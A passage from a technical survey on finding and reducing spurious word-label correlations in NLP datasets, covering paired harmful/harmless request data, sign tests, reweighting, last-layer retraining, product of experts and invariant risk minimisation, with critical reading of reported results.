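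Their general harm dataset contains 522,671 pairs, each with a harmful request and a similar harmless one. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote both, starting from requests in public datasets. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer makes passable twenty pound notes at home, and the harmless one is the same question about stage money. They instructed Claude to keep as many words as possible in common, and half of the pairs differ by seven words or fewer.

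A word that appears in both requests of a pair cannot help to tell them apart. For every word outside a short list of function words, Wu and Wei's program therefore counted the pairs in which only the harmful request contained it and the pairs in which only the harmless one did. When the difference reached 30 pairs, the program added the word to a list so that later pairs would use it in the kind of request where it had appeared less often. The program updated this list every 60 seconds. It later did the same for word pairs, with a threshold of 20.

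Other rules kept out obvious clues to the label. The harmful requests could not contain words such as "hack", "steal" or "illegal", and the harmless ones could not contain phrases such as "without getting caught".

The list slowed the build-up of one-sided words but did not prevent it. By the end, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. For "own", there were 14,815 more pairs with the word only in the harmless request than only in the harmful one. Wu and Wei then edited about half of the one-sided pairs for six groups of words, deleting the word, replacing it or putting it in both requests. One pair has "own" in both, as the harmful request concerns an account that people "do not own" and the harmless request concerns an account they "jointly own". The surplus fell to 7,377 pairs for "never" and 5,988 for "own".

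A sign test shows how significant the remaining imbalance is. If a word appears only in the harmful request in a pairs and only in the harmless one in b pairs, then

z = (a − b)/√(a + b).

Since a + b cannot exceed the total number of pairs, z is at least 10 for "never" and at least 8 for "own". Both would pass any threshold discussed so far. But each surplus is little more than 1% of the pairs, so neither word alone would help a classifier much, though many such words together could.

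Some indirect evidence suggests that the labels are harder to guess than in the public datasets. With the same language model, the same type of probe needed only 32 labelled examples to reach an AUROC of 0.90 on half of the 14 audited datasets, but about 920 on the general harm data. This may be partly because the requests are subtler, and not just because their words are better balanced.

Writing examples in pairs does not remove every clue. Wu and Wei also built a dataset of true and false statements that differ only in the final name or value. For statements about people's given names, a classifier that received one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 because of the spelling. For example, Genichi Kawakami's given name is more likely to be "Gen'ichi" than "Angelo", judging from the spelling alone. Even when the words are perfectly balanced across the dataset, the match between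 two of them can reveal the label.

### The case against balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing can never remove every misleading pattern, and that trying to do so would be a mistake. They point to adversarial filtering, in which dataset makers remove the examples that a model answers easily. Larger models soon did well on the filtered datasets anyway. Within a year or two, accuracy rose from 59% to 86% on SWAG and from 47% to 93% on HellaSWAG, which both ask what is likely to happen next. Schwartz and Stanovsky see this as an arms race in which larger models exploit ever subtler patterns. But larger models may also have become better at the task itself, and the scores alone can't rule that out.

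Schwartz and Stanovsky's theoretical argument about where balancing should stop builds on their point that word pairs can be as misleading as single words. In a dataset with two features, for example, the label might be positive if exactly one of them is present. Each feature is equally common under both labels, but the combination determines the label. Balancing the combinations too would leave nothing to learn. They leave open whether any intermediate level of balancing would remove all the misleading patterns and preserve the task.

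In Schwartz and Stanovsky's own example, balancing single features but not combinations leaves the task fully learnable, and a model cannot solve it by looking at one feature. The compliance benchmark of Sadhu and colleagues applies the same idea to natural language. This suggests that an auditor can balance words and short phrases without destroying the task, although some longer misleading patterns will remain. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing removes some spurious patterns and can improve generalisation.

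Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that complete balance would be undesirable, because readers need default assumptions. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and elephants are usually taller than zebras. A story can contradict either assumption, but most texts leave such things unsaid, so readers have to fill them in. If a training set contained as many unhappy recipients of gifts as happy ones, a model could not learn the usual case from it. They make an exception for social bias, where they see good reason to stop a model from relying on stereotypes.

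This objection is stronger for training data than for test data. Gardner and colleagues distinguish between a useful classifier and a test of understanding. In line with this distinction, an auditor can balance the test set and leave useful defaults in the training set. Balancing one training set is also unlikely to erase everything a pretrained language model has learned from other texts, although Román Jaimes's results show that further training on an unusual mix of examples can be harmful.

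Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer to add examples of negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that models learn how context changes a word's meaning. In practice this overlaps with balancing, because a sarcastic review that uses "amazing" and is labelled negative both teaches the model about sarcasm and weakens the word's association with the positive label.

They also want models to have the option of declining to answer. They gave a RoBERTa-large sentiment classifier a sentence saying only that a film had, to the writer's great surprise, turned out differently than expected. The classifier labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods of interpreting its decision each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. The classifier had to choose one of two labels, and balancing the words would not have made the sentence clearer.

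### Testing the changed data

After any of these changes, the auditor should repeat the audit, starting with a new classifier trained on the whole vocabulary or on part of the input. A filter that rejects words with high z-scores will lower those scores almost automatically, so lower scores are weak evidence of success. Testing features that the filter did not use is more informative.

Because removing data lowers z-scores by itself, the auditor should compare odds ratios or p(l|w) before and after the change.

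The auditor should test added and edited examples separately before merging them with the rest, since their writer may have introduced new words that predict the label. If the examples come in pairs with different labels, both members must go into the same fold. Otherwise, a bag-of-words classifier trained on one member will tend to wrongly give the other the same label, and its score can fall below chance even when some words predict the label.

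The tests should include word pairs, because balanced words can form unbalanced pairs. Suppose "own" and "account" each occur in 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, but all 80 requests with the phrase "own account" are harmless. Each word has a z-score of 0, but the phrase has a z-score of 8.9. Researchers also need to check pairs when they reweight examples instead of changing them.

A flagged pair needs the same judgement as a flagged word. Most questions about one's own account are harmless, so deleting them would make the data less realistic. It would be better to add harmful requests that contain the phrase, such as one from someone who wants to hide stolen money in their own account.

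## Changing how the model is trained

An auditor can also leave the texts as they are and use the flagged words to adjust how the model is trained. This avoids the new clues that edited or generated examples can introduce, but it can't add kinds of examples that the dataset lacks.

### Reweighting the examples

Serrano and colleagues tried to balance thousands of words at once by giving each training example its own weight. The weights qᵢ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. For every word w and label l, the weighted share of l among the examples containing w should be the same as for any other label:

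(Σ qᵢ over examples with w and l) / (Σ qᵢ over examples with w) = 1/L,

where L is the number of labels. The researchers searched for the weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the two sides. To satisfy the conditions on the weights automatically, they wrote qᵢ as exp(zᵢ)/Σ exp(zⱼ) and let the search choose any values of z. During training, they multiplied each example's error by qᵢ times the number of examples, so that an average example still counted once.

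The weights may have to be extreme. In SNLI, 2,368 of the 2,381 examples containing "nobody" are contradictions. To balance the labels of these examples, the other 13 must carry two thirds of their total weight, so each would count about 364 times as much as a contradiction. The 2,381 examples would then carry about as much information as 29 equally weighted ones.

Serrano and colleagues balanced every word that occurred at least 100 times and appeared under every label (3,866 words in SNLI). They measured imbalance as the average absolute difference between a label's share and its target. They also measured it for 200 randomly chosen word pairs per dataset, which the weights had not taken into account. They then trained new models on the reweighted data and used their permutation test to compare accuracy on examples with usual and unusual labels.

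| Dataset | Imbalance of words | Imbalance of word pairs | p-values for RoBERTa-large after reweighting | p-value for a network without pretraining after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| QNLI | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 | 0.26 to 0.76 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| QQP | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |
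| MultiNLI | 0.022 → 0.084 | not measured | not measured | not measured |

On MultiNLI the weights made the imbalance worse, so the researchers dropped that dataset. They suggest that its imbalance was too low to reduce further. But equal weights were an option and would have kept the imbalance at 0.022, so the increase was avoidable. The search may have stopped at a poor solution, or it may have lowered the squared differences while raising the absolute ones.

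Models trained on reweighted SNLI and QQP still showed very strong evidence of bias. The three RoBERTa results on SNLI, converted to z-scores, averaged 10.7 before reweighting and 7.6 after, a drop of about 30%. The average imbalance of the words in SNLI also fell by about 30%, though it fell further for many of the tested words. The evidence of bias grew for the QQP network without pretraining, with the p-value falling from about 10⁻⁶³⁸ to 10⁻⁷⁶². Accuracy on ordinary validation data changed by only about a point.

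Pretraining cannot fully explain the remaining bias, because the networks without pretraining were biased too. Serrano and colleagues offer three other possible explanations. Some examples with unusual labels may be of poor quality, in which case reweighting amplifies their faults. The model also still sees a much smaller variety of examples with unusual labels, however heavily each one is weighted. And word pairs may reintroduce the old associations, since their imbalance grew on all three datasets. The researchers conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias.

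The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because it never varies one while holding the others fixed. The evidence about word pairs is also weaker than it looks, partly because nobody checked whether the models used these pairs. In addition, very unequal weights make any share noisier, so the measured imbalance of a rare pair would tend to rise even if the pair had no connection with the label. A fourth possibility is that the weights had little influence by the end of training. Once a large network fits nearly all its training examples, its errors on them are close to zero, and multiplying those errors by a large weight changes little.

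### Retraining the last layer on balanced groups

A flagged word splits the examples of each label into those with the word and those without it, so a dataset with K labels has 2K groups. MultiNLI has three labels, so splitting it by whether the hypothesis contains a negation gives six groups. A model's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Ravuru and Srivastava measured a worst-group accuracy of 62% for BERT, on neutral pairs with a negation. Such figures can be imprecise because the worst group may be small. This one has only 87 examples in the evaluation data, so the margin of error is about 10 points in either direction.

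Group methods try to raise this lowest figure, and one of those that need the least computation came from an experiment with pictures. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training pictures, waterbirds appeared against water and landbirds against land. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. With the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, nearly as much as one trained only on grey backgrounds (95.5%). The network had learned to recognise the birds but relied too much on the background when classifying them.

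Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, therefore changes only that last step. A neural classifier turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer computes the label from a weighted sum of them. The auditor trains the classifier as usual and then freezes everything except the last layer. Next, the auditor runs a small set of examples, with equally many from each group, through the frozen part and fits a new last layer to the resulting features by logistic regression. In this balanced set, the background no longer predicts the bird, so the new layer should give it little weight.

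The method seems to work because the retraining data is balanced across groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated reports that retraining helped even on imbalanced data. They found no improvement when the retraining data had the same group balance as the original training data. The apparent exceptions had balanced the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong. The method also depends on the information that the frozen layers keep. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard important information before the last layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by using features from all layers.

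Deep Feature Reweighting normally requires people to label the groups. Ravuru and Srivastava instead used the code for UNMASK's patterns to sort the training examples into groups. On CivilComments, they compared UNMASK's patterns with sources of features that need fewer resources, using the same retraining method for each. Worst-group accuracy here is the lowest accuracy among the 16 combinations of eight identities and two labels. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three training runs of BERT.

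| Source of the features | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 58.97% ± 1.32 | 92.59% |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.80% ± 6.91 | 90.44% |
| Language model's suggestions, without statistical tests | 65.10% ± 4.21 | 89.71% |
| PMI words that passed UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.19% ± 0.85 | 90.51% |
| UNMASK | 71.84% ± 1.94 | 90.99% |

The statistical tests seem to have made the PMI words more dependable, since the results varied much less between runs. UNMASK's lead of 3.65 points over those words is less certain, because a t-test on three runs of each gives a p-value of about 0.07, although Ravuru and Srivastava stress that their one-standard-deviation ranges do not overlap.

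However, the lead plausibly reflects which words each method found. The top ten PMI words were all insults, whereas UNMASK's patterns included group names covering six of the eight identities that define the 16 figures. Balancing the data by "idiot" does little to reduce an association between "Muslim" and toxicity. The result of the comparison therefore depends on the goal as well as the method, and an auditor who already knows which groups matter could just list their names.

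Checking whether the model used each pattern added little here. The result in the table uses nine patterns, and adding the tenth, which had failed the stricter test, gave 70.67%. The difference is well within the variation between runs.

Ravuru and Srivastava also say that UNMASK matches the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with hand-labelled groups, but the similar numbers do not show that the methods perform equally well. As Hill and colleagues explain, researchers use two versions of this benchmark, and Kirichenko and colleagues merged all the identities into one feature. The 70.1% is therefore the lowest of four accuracies, not of 16.

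On MultiNLI, retraining only the last layer lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62% to 38% and its overall accuracy by 3.4 points. Ravuru and Srivastava believe that the shortcuts in this task are spread over all three labels in ways that a new last layer cannot correct.

### Product of experts

A product of experts combines two models during training. One receives only the suspected clue, such as the words of the hypothesis, and the other, the main model, receives the whole example. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) calls this method the bias product and multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Training adjusts the main model to make the combined prediction correct. After training, the developer uses only the main model.

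Suppose 90% of the hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions, 5% are neutral and 5% are entailments, and the word-only model has learned these shares. At first, the main model gives each label a probability of 1/3, so the combined prediction is 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. With the usual measure of error, training on an example raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 minus the combined probability of that label.

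| Correct label of a hypothesis with "nobody" | Push in ordinary training | Push with a product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Neutral or entailment | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The typical contradiction now has less than a sixth of its former influence, because the word-only model already predicts it, while the exceptions have more. Each example also lowers each wrong label's score by that label's predicted probability. Among 100 hypotheses with "nobody", the 90 contradictions raise the contradiction score by 0.10 each, and the other ten lower it by 0.90 each. The two effects cancel out, so training does not push the main model to associate the word with contradiction. In ordinary training, the net push would be 90 × 0.67 − 10 × 0.33, or about 57.

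Bayes' rule justifies the multiplication. If the labels are equally common, and the clue and the rest of the example are independent given the label, the probability of a label given the whole example is proportional to the product of its probability given the clue and its probability given the rest. Inference data do not satisfy the independence condition exactly. For example, if a hypothesis containing "nobody" is an entailment, its premise probably describes an empty place.

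The auditor can give the first model only a list of flagged words, give it the whole hypothesis, or use a weak general model, as in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020). In that method, the developer trains the weak model, freezes it, and then trains the main model to learn from its errors. The developer doesn't have to identify the biases in advance, because the weak model can pick them up during training, but can't be sure that the weak model has learned only biases.

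*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports an experiment from April 2026 with a small ELECTRA model on SNLI. Accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, and agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. On 150 test examples with a negation and many shared words, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a gain of about six examples.

The study divided each example's weight by the hypothesis-only model's confidence raised to the power 1.5, although its title implies that it multiplied probabilities. Confidence is the highest probability the model gives to any label, whether or not that label is correct. An entailment with "nobody" therefore loses weight along with the contradictions, even though a true product of experts would emphasise it. The published weights also do not match this formula. They differ by a factor of ten between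 examples with confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, where the formula gives a factor of 3.7.

The drop in agreement is also hard to interpret. A perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model is right. The study gives that model's accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in a table. Only the second figure is compatible with the reported agreement, because two models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must agree on at least 46.8% of examples. If 45.8% is correct, the reweighted model agreed with the hypothesis-only model about as often as a perfect classifier would. But other researchers' hypothesis-only models reached 67% or more on SNLI, so this one missed many of the clues.

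Ravuru and Srivastava tested a true product of experts on both of their tasks. On HANS, a set of inference pairs with misleading shared words, it raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%. A variant that also balanced the groups reached 65.0%, a gain of 12.6 points, and lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by at most 1.2 points. Wu and colleagues had gained about as much by filtering and adding data. RoBERTa, which started at 74.5%, gained only 4.1 points.

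Even after the gain, BERT was far from solving HANS. When the hypothesis merely reused words from the premise without following from it, accuracy rose from 10% to 55%, though this result varied by more than 18 points between training runs. When the hypothesis was a continuous stretch of the premise, such as "the doctor slept" taken from a longer sentence with another meaning, accuracy rose only from 1% to 19%.

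On CivilComments, the product of experts gave a higher worst-group accuracy with the PMI words (69.34%) than with UNMASK's patterns (65.96%), reversing the order found with the other method. A t-test on three runs of each gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the evidence for this reversal is at least as strong as the evidence for UNMASK's lead with the other method.

Worst-group accuracy does not show which kinds of error changed. Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK's model with the average of the three models that used other feature lists. For all eight identities, UNMASK's model was more accurate on harmless comments, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on toxic ones, by up to 5.9 points. Averaged over the 16 groups, all the models were within 0.6 points of each other. Suppressing the identity terms reduced false alarms about people who mention their identity, but the model then missed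 more attacks on them. Which list is better depends on how a website weighs these two errors, so an auditor should report both for each identity.

### Learning only the stable associations

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires no list of suspicious words. It does require training data from at least two environments, such as two websites, and it penalises a model for relying on an association whose strength differs between them. In its usual form, training minimises

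Σ [Rₑ + λ(dRₑ/dw)²], summed over the environments e,

where Rₑ is the model's average error in environment e after multiplying all its scores by w. The derivative is taken at w = 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If making the model slightly more or less confident would reduce its error in some environment, the derivative is not zero and the model pays a penalty.

Suppose a word agrees with the label 70% of the time in one source and 90% in another. A model that relies on the word might learn the pooled rate of 80%, which makes it too confident in the first source and too cautious in the second. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes this mismatch, and the model can avoid the penalty by ignoring the word. If the word agreed with the label 80% of the time in both sources, IRM would impose no penalty and would do the same as ordinary training.

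Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the origin of a shortcut matters. They created shortcuts in three ways:

- Label-generated: they inserted neutral words such as "moon" or "sun" according to the label.
- Confounded: a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word.
- Selection bias: they kept mostly examples in which an existing property, such as the length of the text, matched the label.

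Each shortcut was more strongly correlated with the label in one training environment than in the other, and the correlation was reversed in the test data. The table shows test accuracy with ordinary training and with IRM.

| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews, helpful or not | News articles, four topics | Film descriptions, thriller or romance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
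| Confounded | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM helped in all nine cases, but it lowered scores by 2 to 12 points on data where the shortcut still worked. The gains were largest for label-generated shortcuts, mainly because ordinary training did so badly on two of those datasets. Grunenwald and colleagues conclude that a shortcut's origin matters less than whether the environments show that its association with the label is unstable.

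The evidence for confounded shortcuts is inconsistent, however. When the researchers tuned λ, ordinary training beat every version of IRM on all three confounded datasets and at every level of label noise, but according to the caption, IRM always won. They also chose λ by accuracy under the reversed shortcut, which an auditor could not normally measure in advance. They trained only a last layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, so the results may not carry over to models in which every layer is trained.

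Origin also affects which environments can expose a shortcut. If a hidden variable influences the label more strongly in one environment than in another, Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM systematically fails, because no stable relationship remains for it to find. The opposite problem arises when all environments share the same bias. SNLI's workers all followed the same instructions, so dividing the data by worker would probably leave "nobody" strongly associated with contradiction in every part. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which IRM helped little when the environments were MultiNLI's natural genres, but worked better when researchers built environments that differed in a known bias. An auditor could use the flagged words to build such environments.

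Words with a meaning of their own are harder to suppress than "moon" or "sun". In another experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues used film reviews in which the name Morgan Freeman usually went with praise and Adam Sandler with criticism. With ordinary training, accuracy was 75.9% on unaltered reviews and 57.4% when the name pointed to the wrong label. With a strong penalty, these accuracies were 71.6% and 67.1%, so the model relied less on the names but was also less accurate on unaltered reviews.

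That improvement was uneven. The misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points but raised it on positive ones by 5.1, so the average drop of 4.9 points understates how much the names affected the model's predictions. A weaker penalty (λ = 10) gave slightly better overall accuracy than ordinary training (74.5% against 73.9%), but reduced the average drop only from 18.6 points to 14.6.
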